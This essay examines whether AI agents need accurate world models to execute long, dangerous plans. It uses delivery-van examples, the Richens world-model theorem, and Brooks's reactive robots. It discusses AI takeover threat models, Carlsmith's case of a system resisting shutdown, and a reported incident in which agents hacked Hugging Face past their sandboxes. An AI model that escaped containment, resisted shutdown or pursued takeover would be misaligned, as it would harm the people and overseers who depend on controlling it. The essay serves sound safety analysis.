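# Do AI agents need an accurate model of the world to carry out long, dangerous plans?

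## What a world model is and how one can be wrong

A world model is whatever in an agent lets it predict how its surroundings will change, especially in response to its own actions. An agent is a program that acts, observes the effects and uses them to adjust what it does next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines "agent" in much the same way. Researchers disagree about whether agents need an accurate world model to carry out long plans. The question matters for AI safety because some of the catastrophes people worry about would require long plans, and because AI systems can perform well on tasks where their world models look poor.

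In the standard example, a system can give correct directions between almost any two corners of a city, even though those directions, put together, imply a street map that could not exist, with streets that run at impossible angles and pass over one another. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports this in networks trained on Manhattan taxi rides. Such a system may be less competent than it looks, or navigation may depend less on an accurate map than most people suppose.

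### Predicting the next state

In 1943, before AI was a field, the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could use it to try out alternatives before acting, as Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts. Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, quotes several definitions of "world model" from the AI literature and notes that the field has not agreed on one.

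The most exact definition comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from trial and reward. There a world model takes the current state of the surroundings and an action, and returns the next state, or a probability for each possible next state. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, write the true probabilities as P(s′ | s, a), the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. They count as a world model any approximation P̂ whose error stays within some bound ε:

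|P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)| ≤ ε

How closely the predictions match what really happens is the model's fidelity, so a smaller ε means higher fidelity.

An agent's policy chooses its actions, and its world model does not. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy as a rule that takes the agent's history and task and returns an action. Some programs keep the world model separate from the policy, while others have only a policy, which contains whatever they have learned about the world.

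A world model can be explicit or implicit. Designers build an explicit model deliberately and can inspect its contents. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, Marcus gives the example of a video game, whose model might include detailed maps, the location of each character and the contents of the hero's bag. An implicit model is one that nobody built in, so researchers have to infer it from a system's behaviour or from the numbers inside its network, and they can disagree about whether it exists. Large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, are the usual example.

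The horizon is the number of steps, or amount of time, between an action and its intended result. Long horizons make accurate prediction harder because each prediction builds on the one before. If each prediction has a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, a chain of 100 predictions has only about a 37% chance of being right throughout.

That arithmetic matters most for an agent that works in open loop, meaning it settles on a plan and carries it out without checking the results along the way. In closed loop, the agent observes the results as it goes and corrects its course. Engineers have long used a version called model predictive control, which Zhu describes, where the agent plans several steps ahead, takes only the first, observes the result, and plans again. The model then has to be good enough to pick the next step, and a mistake about step fifty can often be corrected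 later, unless an irreversible step comes before the correction. An irreversible step is one that nobody can undo or retry if it fails.

### Three faults on six corners

"The model is wrong" can mean quite different things, as a small invented town illustrates. A delivery van drives around the town, which has six corners and six streets. No street joins corners A and D.

```
A---B---C
    |   |
D---E---F
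```

At each of the town's six corners, the van can try to go north, south, east or west, so a complete model of the town contains 24 predictions. A prediction that the van will stay put because there is no street in that direction counts as one of them.

Suppose first that the van's map is right except that it shows a street between A and D that doesn't exist. Two of its 24 predictions are false (south from A and north from D), but the map still describes a possible town. Trips from A to C are unaffected. A trip from B to D may be affected, because the map shows two routes of equal length, through A and through E. If the van takes the one through A, it comes to a dead end, turns round and arrives after four blocks instead of two. In open loop it would never arrive. Once the van has observed the mistake, deleting the street from the map fixes every future trip that would have used it, because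 the van plans every trip from the same map.

If the van has a map that covers only the four eastern corners, B, C, E and F, and is correct in every detail, the map makes 14 of the 24 predictions, all of them true, and none of the other ten. Deliveries among those four corners go perfectly. Such a map is a local model, which covers only the agent's immediate surroundings or task, whereas a global model covers the whole domain that a plan passes through.

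For a trip from C to D, the van can only head roughly the right way and look around as it goes. At B it finds one street going west and another going south, and the map gives no reason to prefer either. West leads to the dead end at A, and going that way makes the trip five blocks instead of three. Usually that is only a nuisance, but if the battery lasts four blocks, the van is stranded at E. It saw everything visible at each corner, but the wrong turn had already used the charge it needed. A blank region in the map is harmful in tasks like this one, where the agent must choose correctly before it gets the relevant information.

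The third van has no map, only rules that it has picked up from a record of past trips. In that record, drivers going from A or B to F always went by way of C, so nobody ever came down from B to E and then turned east. The van's rules for corner E reflect this:

- After arriving from D, it can go east to F.
- After arriving from B, there is no street to the east.

The rules give the right result for every recorded trip, but they imply a map in which corner E both has an eastern street and lacks one. The only way to draw that map is to put two different corners on the same spot, and a map with many such corners would not resemble any real city. These rules form a fragmented model, which means they are useful locally but do not fit together into one consistent picture.

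The fault shows up on a detour but not on familiar trips. Suppose roadworks close the street between C and F, so the only way from A to F runs through B and E. When the van reaches E from B, its rules include no street to the east, although it may have driven down that street the day before on its way from D. If it detects the street, it can add a rule for arrivals from B, but this fixes only that case. Other rules may depend on the last three turns, or the last ten, and each may need its own correction, whereas the van with one wrong street on its map needed only one.

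The fragmented rules lack coherence. A coherent model is one consistent picture, so it treats a situation the same way however it was reached. Vafa and colleagues define this precisely for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules. Any two sequences of moves that end in the same state must allow the same continuations, and sequences that end in different states must differ in at least one continuation.

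Coherence and fidelity don't always go together, so a high score on familiar tasks is weak evidence of a coherent model. On a test made up only of trips like those in the record, the fragmented rules would get full marks. The van with the wrong street might score lower, even though its model is better for almost any unfamiliar job.

### Weak and strong senses of having a world model

Researchers also mean different things when they say a network "has" a world model. In the weak sense, a network has one if researchers can decode the state of the world from its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They usually do this with a probe, a simple function fitted to the activations to predict some fact about the situation, such as which corner the van has reached. If the probe also works on cases it wasn't fitted to, the activations contain that information.

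*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, and the network receives images of it from a camera. The world model is the robot's position on a simplified floor plan. The network contains that model if some simple function recovers the position from the network's internal state.

On its own, this is too easy to satisfy, so they add conditions. They call a world model "learned" only if an equally simple function could not have read the same information directly from the input, and "emergent" only if such a function could not read it from the output. A world model is "causal" if it affects the network's output, which experimenters can check by altering the representation and seeing whether the output changes.

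The condition about the input excludes more than one might expect, because texts about neighbouring places share much of their vocabulary. If each word is given a fixed list of numbers that records only which other words it tends to appear with, those numbers already contain rough information about where cities are. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) concludes that decoding alone cannot distinguish a representation of geography from these word associations. A successful probe also does not establish that the network relies on what the probe finds, a point that *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) repeats from earlier work.

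Li and colleagues also deliberately leave out the effects of actions. A network could meet all their conditions by representing where the van is, even if it couldn't predict where a left turn would take it. Mitchell describes a scale by the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas that shows how much this omits. The lowest level is a look-up table of memorised answers. The next level is a map of the solar system, which shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can also show where they will be tomorrow. Only a simulator can work out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were heavier. Planning relies on answering questions of this last kind, because comparing two plans means working out what would happen under each.

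In the strong sense, a world model must also be coherent, the agent must use it to choose actions, and it must carry over to new situations, as a proper map of the six corners carries over to the day of the roadworks. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) includes the requirement of use in its definition for language-model agents, under which a piece of information belongs to the agent's world model when the agent can use it to choose, verify or revise later actions. Much of the disagreement over whether language models have world models seems to come from one side asserting the weak sense while the other denies the strong one, though both can be right about the same network.

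### The argument in dispute

The sceptical argument about long, dangerous plans has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Carrying out a long catastrophic plan requires an accurate global model of the world.
2. AI systems have no such model.
3. So AI systems cannot carry out such a plan.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun comes close to this position. Digital Watch's *AI pioneer says concerns over AI are exaggerated* reports that he called the existential threat "complete B.S." and argued that large language models lack persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world. He lists more defects than premise 2 does, so his case does not rest on world models alone. He has not softened since. An October 2026 article is headlined *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

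The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Both premises are imprecise, and one unclear point is how accurate a model has to be. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2022) restricts its analysis to systems with strategic awareness. These systems make plans using models that represent "with reasonable accuracy" what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment. Carlsmith's rough standard is that the system could do about as well as humans at answering questions such as what would happen if it tried to stop them from turning it off. The Go-playing program AlphaGo does not qualify, because it models only the board. The standard is demanding, but humans meet it even though their models of the world contain errors and gaps. If premise 1 requires much more accuracy than this, it would rule out human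 conspirators too.

Premise 2 describes current systems, so the conclusion holds only as long as that description stays true. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), LeCun himself regards large language models as a dead end and left Meta to build world models at his company AMI. If that project succeeds, premise 2 will be false of its products, and the argument will give no reassurance about them.

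The main views differ over which premises they accept. People who think that long plans require accurate world models accept premise 1, but they need not be sceptics. Richens and colleagues, who proved a theorem to this effect for agents that can reach many different goals, infer that any agent with that ability must already have learned such a model. People who think that local skill and feedback are enough deny premise 1 and can accept premise 2 in full. Their slogan is the roboticist Rodney Brooks's remark that "the world is its own best model". Others deny premise 2, including OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, whom Mitchell quotes as saying that a network trained to predict text "is learning a world model". Those who think the world is too unpredictable for long strategic plans can accept both premises and extend the second to every planner, human or artificial. If they are right, better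 training would not make such plans work.

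## The view that long plans require accurate world models

The usual argument for premise 1 is that errors compound over a long chain of predictions. That makes an accurate model useful but not necessary, since an agent might reach distant goals in another way, such as with a large stock of good habits. The view that long plans require accurate world models depends on the stronger claim that no other way exists.

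Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby made an early attempt at such a claim with the good regulator theorem, in their 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, such as a thermostat. Richens and colleagues think the theorem proves much less than the paper's title suggests. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its surroundings as orderly as possible must have a deterministic policy, meaning it always responds to the same state with the same action. The theorem's "model" is just this policy. But a rule that assigns the same action to every state is also a deterministic policy, and nobody could work out from that rule what the surroundings are like.

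In 2025, Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind offered a stronger theorem. It uses what an agent can achieve to derive how accurate a world model the agent's behaviour must contain.

### The agents and goals in the theorem

The theorem applies to an idealised world with a finite number of states. The agent always sees which state it is in, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent can reach any state from any other. The delivery van's six-corner town meets all of these conditions.

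The simplest goal is to bring about some state either now, at the next step, or eventually. An agent may have to achieve several of these sub-goals in order, and the number of sub-goals is the goal depth, n. Because depth counts sub-goals rather than time, "eventually reach corner F" has depth 1 even if the trip takes a week.

Goals can also include alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either carry out a fixed sequence of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. A competent robot has to compare the two options, because looking for the engineer is better if the repair is hard, but attempting the repair may be better if the engineer is hard to find.

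The failure rate, δ, measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible agent in the same world. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent stays within its failure rate on every goal up to depth n and never acts at random. It makes no assumptions about how the agent works internally or how it was trained.

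### How an agent's choices reveal a model

Suppose the street between E and F now has a gate. When the van drives east from E, it gets through the gate 70% of the time and otherwise stays at E. An observer who doesn't know this figure and can't look inside the van's software can still work it out by giving the van goals and watching its first move.

Each goal involves ten attempts at the gate, and the van can achieve it in either of two ways:

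- Sound the horn, then make ten attempts and get through at most k times.
- Flash the lights, then make ten attempts and get through more than k times.

After the first action, the van has no real decisions left. It drives back to E after each attempt, which is always possible in this kind of world, and the rest depends on the gate. Because sounding the horn rules out the second alternative and flashing the lights rules out the first, the first action shows which alternative the van treats as more likely.

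The observer then repeats the offer with different values of k. These are the chances near the point where a perfect van changes its mind:

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Lights |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Lights |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Horn |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Horn |

A perfect van switches from the lights to the horn at k = 7, so the observer divides seven by ten and estimates the probability at 0.7. A van with a failure rate of 0.1 would switch at the same point, because the less likely alternative is never close enough in probability to the other to be acceptable. With a failure rate of 0.5, the van may choose an alternative only half as likely as the other, so it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving an estimate of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. More attempts make the estimate more precise, because the share of successes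 tends to stay closer to 70%.

The observer repeats this for every corner, direction and outcome to get the full set of transition probabilities. The van doesn't have to complete any of the goals, because the observer needs only its first choices. Richens and colleagues conclude that learning a policy this competent is "informationally equivalent" to learning an accurate world model.

### How accurate the model has to be

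Ten attempts at the gate make a goal of depth 21, with one sub-goal for the first action and two for each attempt. For a goal depth of n and a failure rate of δ, the error in each recovered probability satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

where P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate.

For an event as uncertain as a coin toss (P = 0.5), an agent with a failure rate of δ = 0.1 at depth n = 10 has an error of at most about 0.25. This is a weak constraint, since the estimate could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. At n = 101, the limit falls to about 0.07. Greater depth can also make up for a high failure rate. For an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible one (δ = 0.9), the limit is also about 0.07 at n = 1,001. This is the strongest support for the view that long plans require accurate models, because even an agent that usually fails at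 very deep goals must have an accurate model if its failure rate stays within a limit below 1 on all of them.

The bound is much weaker for rare events. With P = 0.001, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.005, which is five times the probability itself. A goal of that depth allows 50 attempts, and a one-in-a-thousand event has about a 95% chance of never happening in that many. An agent that treated the event as impossible would make the same choices in the observer's test as one that knew the true figure. Richens and colleagues accept that agents with limited depth or some failures need not learn every rare transition. This could matter a great deal for a dangerous plan, because if an agent took the same one-in-a-thousand risk a thousand times, the event would have about a 63% chance of happening at least once.

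When outcomes are certain, so that P is 0 or 1, the bound permits no error for any failure rate below 1. In a town without gates, an agent that meets the theorem's conditions must therefore have a perfect map in this sense. The van whose map shows a false street from A to D does not meet them. An observer could give it a goal that can be met in either of two ways, by driving south from A and ending up at D or by driving south from A and ending up somewhere else. Going by its map, the van would choose D and fail every time, while a perfect agent would always succeed. One wrong street therefore gives the van a failure rate of 1 on this goal, even though most of its deliveries go well.

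### Short-sighted agents, a small experiment and an extension

A second theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that an agent doesn't need an accurate world model if its goals must all come true right after its first action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. If two gates open equally often, either choice is optimal, whether they open 1% of the time or 99%. Even a perfect policy for immediate goals therefore doesn't narrow the range of possible values for any particular transition probability.

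Richens and colleagues also tried their method in a small artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on records of random wandering, from 500 to 10,000 steps long, and then tested them with goals of depths up to 600. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171, with the least training and the shallowest goals, to 0.031. For scale, the average probability of five possible outcomes is 0.2.

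The amount of training affected the error more than the depth of the goals did. Deeper goals lowered the error from 0.171 to 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps, and from 0.066 to 0.031 for those trained on 10,000. The drop was smaller for the less-trained agents, presumably because they had not learned anything more accurate for the observer to find.

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about any of them. The method still worked because the agents did well enough on average, which is encouraging for its use on real systems, since they will also fail completely at some goals. However, these agents planned with an explicit model learned from the records. The experiment therefore tested whether an observer can recover a model from an agent that has one, and provides no evidence that an agent built without a model would acquire one.

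*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random. The observer now looks at which first action the agent is more likely to take. The result holds if the failure rate is below one half. At one half, an agent could toss a coin at every either-or choice and stay within its permitted failure rate, so the observer would learn nothing from its choices. The bound is also looser. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101, it is about 0.12, compared with 0.07 for an agent that never acts at random.

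The extension also covers agents that see their surroundings only partly or not at all. Cifuentes acknowledges that this is counterintuitive, because an agent can then need a model of the world even if every place looks the same to it. This follows from the peculiar goals that the proof uses. A blindfolded van could sound its horn and then drive around at random, and it would eventually make ten attempts at the gate. It would only need to know in advance how often the gate opens, and it could achieve the goal without knowing it had done so.

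The result no longer holds in general if the goals concern only what the agent can observe. For example, an agent that sees the same thing everywhere can perform perfectly without knowing anything about the world behind its observations. A penalty for slowness might also invalidate the result, since wandering would no longer be the best strategy. Real tasks usually have deadlines, and agents have to judge their progress from what they can see, so the extended theorem is further from real life than it first appears.

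Cifuentes's other improvement makes the theorem apply to less capable agents. With ten attempts at the gate, "at most seven successes" covers 968 sequences of successes and failures, and the original proof requires the agent to handle all of them as one goal. Cifuentes uses simpler choices, such as whether the gate is more likely to open three times in a row or stay shut twice in a row. These choices reveal the transition probabilities if the agent never acts at random, has a failure rate below one half and is competent at choosing between two such sequences.

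### Opposite conclusions from the same premise

If long plans require accurate world models, today's AI systems can't carry out such plans with poor models. Seeing these systems succeed at long plans would therefore show that their models aren't poor.

In May 2024, when a departing OpenAI researcher called for urgent work on controlling very intelligent AI, Yann LeCun replied that the field first needed the "beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat. According to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, he makes this comparison because cats have a mental model of the physical world.

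In an April 2026 talk, LeCun said that almost none of today's agentic systems can predict the outcomes of their actions (Brown University, 2026). His slides contrast two ways to build an agent (French Tech Journal, 2026). The first kind of agent, in which LeCun includes those based on language models, chooses an action directly from the current state, with "no way to imagine the effect of actions". The second uses a world model to predict the consequences of possible actions and uses those predictions to plan.

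He made the same case in Seoul on 12 October 2026, according to *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026). *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that at the same event he called an AI takeover science fiction and said current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. He also said that AI only reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development.

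That exception weakens the reassurance, because software is one of the main ways an AI agent can affect the outside world. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini reports that LeCun had "zero concerns" about such incidents. He said that the agents were doing what people had asked them to do, and he blamed the badly designed sandboxes meant to contain them. Better sandboxes might well have prevented the hack, but that doesn't settle how capable the agents were. His explanation is consistent with the agents having predicted how Hugging Face's systems would respond, but also with their having succeeded by trial and error.

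LeCun finds the lack of a world model only partly reassuring. Toback (2026) reports in *The Agentic Surge* that LeCun called agents based on language models a "recipe for disaster" because they lack one. An agent that can't foresee the effects of its actions may be unable to plan a takeover but could still cause serious accidents. LeCun's slides describe the planned agents, which would have world models, as "controllable and safe", so his confidence in future systems does not depend on their lacking such models.

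Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, makes a similar diagnosis in his 2025 essay on generative AI's failure to induce robust world models, but he is less reassured by it. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he complains that the models of 2025 could not reliably solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, with eight discs. He would not want to entrust "global infrastructure or the future of humanity" to a system that can't do arithmetic. He worries that people will rely on systems that aren't reliable enough. He has also called on scientists, governments and corporations to work together to reduce the risks from AI, including its use by bad actors. Neither danger requires the AI itself to form a long plan, so a poor world model offers little protection against them.

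Others doubt that the mistakes Marcus points to are good evidence of a missing world model. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that humans don't have world models in the pure sense either, only messy patterns of thought that approximate one when they work well. If he is right, a system's silly mistakes show that its approximation is worse than a human's in some respects, which is a difference of degree.

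Richens and colleagues also infer from the theorem that, for some sets of simple tasks, an agent that learns to do them all must know enough about the world to do, in principle, any task in it. Developers could therefore train an agent only on harmless tasks and still give it the knowledge it needs for a harmful plan. Someone who reasons this way will take each new success at long, varied tasks as evidence that the agent already has an accurate world model.

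Richens and colleagues also find the theorem partly reassuring. If a capable agent's policy contains an accurate model of the world, safety researchers might be able to extract the model and use it to check the agent's plans, and the model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable. They also think the theorem limits how capable agents can become. *General agents need world models*, a conference poster by Richens, Abel and colleagues on the same result, states this limit as an inequality in which an agent's capability can't exceed its ability to understand and simulate the world. If nobody can learn how a domain works, an agent isn't guaranteed to succeed at long tasks in it. The agent would have to learn as it went along, and only as fast as it could interact with the world.

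### Many goals and a single plan

The theorem alone supports neither the reassuring nor the alarming inference, because it covers only agents that are competent at many different goals. It doesn't cover a van that has memorised one delivery route with a thousand turns and can do nothing else. The van could complete that route perfectly, and an observer would learn nothing about any other street from its behaviour.

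A catastrophic plan is also a single goal, or a small group of goals. An AI system with a poor world model fails at some goals, but the catastrophic plan might not be among them. Similarly, success at long software tasks is evidence of a good model of software only if the tasks are varied enough to rule out memorised routines. Even then, it is much weaker evidence of a good model of how governments or armies would react.

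The best reply is that a long plan in the real world, unlike a fixed delivery route, would keep producing problems that nobody had prepared for, so an agent would need something close to general competence to complete it. The plan would also change the world around it, while the theorem covers only new goals in a world that stays the same. Richens and Everitt concluded in 2024 that agents that can adapt to many different changes in their surroundings must have learned a causal model, which records what causes what. For some worlds, this takes strictly more knowledge than the 2025 theorem requires. I find this reply fairly convincing for plans that would take years and involve many people, but much less so for plans that consist mostly of one kind of task.

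The theorem also proves only that an observer can extract a model from the agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues say it does not establish that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. In principle, an agent could store the right first action for every goal in a table, and an observer could extract the transition probabilities from that. A table covering every goal is impossible in practice because, as Cifuentes points out, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. But the proof needs only a small selection of goals. An observer could extract an accurate model from an agent that had memorised the answers to just those goals, even though the agent itself could not use the model.

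Extraction can also hide fragmentation. The observer records one probability for each corner, direction and outcome, so its table is consistent even if the agent's own rules conflict. The van with fragmented rules can drive east from E when it has come from D, but not when it has come from B. If it always approached E from D during the test, the observer would correctly record a street from E to F and miss the problem. A goal that required the van to go from B to E and then straight to F would expose it. The full theorem includes such goals, but the smaller selection used in the proof does not. An agent can therefore do well on a limited range of long tasks and still have the kind of fragmentation that Vafa and colleagues found in their taxi networks.

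The real world also breaks the theorem's assumptions. It changes over time, agents see only a small part of it, and, perhaps most importantly for catastrophes, some steps are irreversible. The theorem assumes that an agent can always return to any earlier state, and the proof depends on this because the van has to return to the gate for every new attempt. Richens and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that the limits on agents are even stricter in more realistic worlds. This seems plausible, because an agent that gets only one attempt has more reason to predict its result correctly.

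In the theorem, the agent needs a model even though it sees the result of every action. The van has to choose between its horn and its lights before its first attempt at the gate, and nothing it observes later can undo that choice. The case for accurate models is therefore strongest for plans that an agent must commit to before it sees the relevant evidence. If an agent can divide a plan into immediate goals and knows which one to pursue next, the second theorem implies that it doesn't need the transition probabilities. Brooks's opposing thesis is that intelligent behaviour in general can arise from acting and observing in this way.

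## The view that local skill and feedback can replace an accurate model

Brooks, who built mobile robots at MIT, argued in his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation" that a robot could behave intelligently without a central model of its surroundings. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he wrote that the world is "its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail. A robot only has to "sense it appropriately and often enough". His examples are machines that collect drink cans and climb over obstacles, and he wasn't writing about catastrophes. But if he is right about intelligent behaviour in general, premise 1 of the sceptical argument is false, and a poor world model would not prevent an AI system from carrying out a long plan.

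### Robots that look instead of remembering

One of the robots in Brooks's laboratory, Herbert, wandered around offices and took empty cans from people's desks. The parts of its control system did not communicate with each other. A laser system found a can and lined the robot up with it. The arm's controller monitored the wheels and began to search for a can when they stopped turning. The fingers closed whenever something broke a beam of infrared light between them, so a person could hand Herbert a can and it would carry on as if it had found the can itself. Herbert did not predict what would happen next, so it had no predictions to revise when something unusual happened.

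The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied to Brooks in the same journal issue with *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), which describes Brooks's approach as treating the world as external memory. Kirsh calls behaviour "situation-determined" if the current situation is enough to determine what to do next, as in a jigsaw puzzle. If the shapes of the pieces and the part already finished leave only one place for each piece, nobody needs to plan the order in advance. This is true whether the puzzle has twenty pieces or two thousand, so the length of a task doesn't by itself create a need for a world model.

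Kirsh thinks this approach has a limit. A creature with concepts can recognise what different things have in common and consider combinations it has never met, and he doubts that corridor-following robots are a step towards that ability. But he thinks a creature can do more than react without having a detailed world model. It can remember similar cases, draw analogies and take advice, all of which require concepts but can work without such a model.

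Brooks's laboratory also built Toto, a robot that used a map. Toto recognised landmarks such as walls and corridors, linked neighbouring ones, and could travel to a place that someone chose by pressing a button. The map consisted of many small processes, with no central copy, and Toto never worked out a complete route. Brooks reports that globally consistent maps still formed. According to *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, he later remarked that critics often took his 1991 paper to advocate no representation at all. Toto suggests the more moderate view that a robot can pick up what is in front of it without a model but benefits from one when its destination is out of sight.

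The argument also applies to agents without bodies. *Intelligence without Robots*, another reply to Brooks, proposed operating systems and databases as real environments for studying agents. His advice suits these environments well, since a program can list the files in a folder instead of remembering them, and can often run the code to see whether a change works.

### Planning a few steps at a time

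Receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control, is a compromise between reacting and planning everything in advance. The agent plans a few steps ahead and replans after every step, so the end of its plan keeps moving forward. It needs a good model only of the places it could reach within those few steps. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm* supports this idea with a proof that an agent can choose a near-optimal action if it samples enough information about the states near its current one.

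The computation this method needs grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead, and the same paper shows that this growth is unavoidable without further assumptions. If a van can go in four directions at each corner, it has 1,024 possible five-step plans and about 1.1 trillion twenty-step plans. Agents therefore usually look only a short way ahead and then estimate how promising the resulting position is. A chess player, for example, might look four moves ahead and judge that the position favours White. A rule for making such estimates is called a value function.

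### How quickly errors accumulate

Looking again helps because prediction errors can add up over several steps. Suppose that each one-step prediction has an error of at most ε, which now means that the predicted probability of any outcome or group of outcomes is within ε of the true one. A forecast two steps ahead combines the errors of both steps, so it can be off by up to 2ε. By the same reasoning, a forecast t steps ahead can be off by up to tε. *Performance Bound* (2024) gives the full argument.

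If the agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, its estimate of the reward at step t can also be off by up to tε. Adding these errors over a plan of H steps gives

ε + 2ε + … + Hε = εH(H + 1)/2 ≈ εH²/2

For ε = 0.01 and H = 100, the estimated value of the plan can be wrong by about 50, out of a maximum of 100. This bound is a version of the simulation lemma from *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002). Because it grows with the square of H, a plan ten times as long can have an error a hundred times as large.

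For example, a van's model might leave out the possibility that its engine fails for good. The van sets out to make 100 deliveries, earning one point for each, and on every delivery there is a 1% chance of such a failure. The model predicts 100 points, but the expected score is only about 63. The gap is 37 rather than the 50 given by the simple formula, which ignores the fact that the engine can fail only once.

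Now suppose the van observes its true state after every five steps. Each forecast then starts from the latest observation, so the forecast behind any one action can be off by at most 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. Over the whole job, the errors in the van's reward estimates add up to at most 3 points instead of 50, and this total grows in proportion to the number of steps rather than to its square.

However, the agent still averages only 63 points in the van with the unreliable engine. Each observation tells it whether the engine has failed, which makes its forecasts much better but doesn't keep the engine running. Feedback improves the result only if the agent can respond to it, for example by stopping at a garage when the engine starts to make a noise.

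### Learning to recover from mistakes

A similar pattern appears in imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert and may have no explicit world model at all. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that an imitator's errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose that a program has learned to steer from recordings of an expert driver and would choose the wrong action once in every 1,000 situations of the kind the expert met. On a drive of T steps with an error rate of ε, the expected number of mistakes can be as high as

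T²ε

For a drive of 100 steps, this is 10 mistakes. The program has about a 10% chance of making at least one, and a single mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went, such as the edge of the road. The recordings don't cover that situation, so the program may keep making mistakes until the end of the drive.

A follow-up by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The program drives, and the expert records what they would have done in each situation it gets into. The program then trains on the old and new examples together, and the process repeats, so it learns what to do at the edge of the road as well as in the middle. In the paper's tests on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed earlier methods. *Efficient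 Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) also attributes the advantage of such interactive methods to the learner seeing the results of its own behaviour during training.

If the program now has an error rate of ε in the situations that it gets itself into, the extra cost of its mistakes is at most

uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always get back on course at a cost of 3, the limit for the same drive falls from 10 to 0.3. But if a mistake is impossible to recover from, u can be as large as T, and the limit goes back up to T²ε. Whether errors grow slowly or quickly therefore depends on how recoverable the task is, as well as on how good the training is.

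This result is some of the best evidence for Brooks's side because it shows that an agent can complete a long task with few errors by learning good responses, without being given a model to plan with. Its main weakness as evidence about dangerous plans is that DAgger needs an expert who can say what to do in every unusual situation, and no such expert exists for a plan that nobody has carried out. An agent could learn from its own successes and failures instead, but only if it had enough attempts.

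### Models that are right only about what matters

Some agents do plan with a model, but one that would look wrong as a description of the world. Suppose that a van in the six-corner town delivers only to corner F, and that at each corner it either follows the signposts to F or waits. It could replace its map with the number of blocks left to go:

| Corner | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
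| Blocks left | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

This model treats B and D as one place, and C and E as another. It is a very poor map, but it perfectly predicts the van's arrival time for any combination of driving and waiting. If the customer moves to A, the model becomes useless, because B is one block from A and D is three.

Researchers call a model like this value-equivalent, meaning that for a given set of policies it predicts the same total reward as the real world would give, whatever else it gets wrong. Grimm and colleagues introduced the principle in 2020, arguing that how a model is built should depend on its purpose. The principle is compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues because the theorem applies to agents that can achieve many different goals, while an agent with a single goal can ignore details that don't affect that goal.

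The best-known example is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. Unlike its predecessor AlphaZero, which needed the rules of each game, MuZero learns its own model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three networks. The first turns an observation, such as a Go board, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an imagined move and produces the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The third uses a hidden state to predict which moves are worth considering and how the game will turn out.

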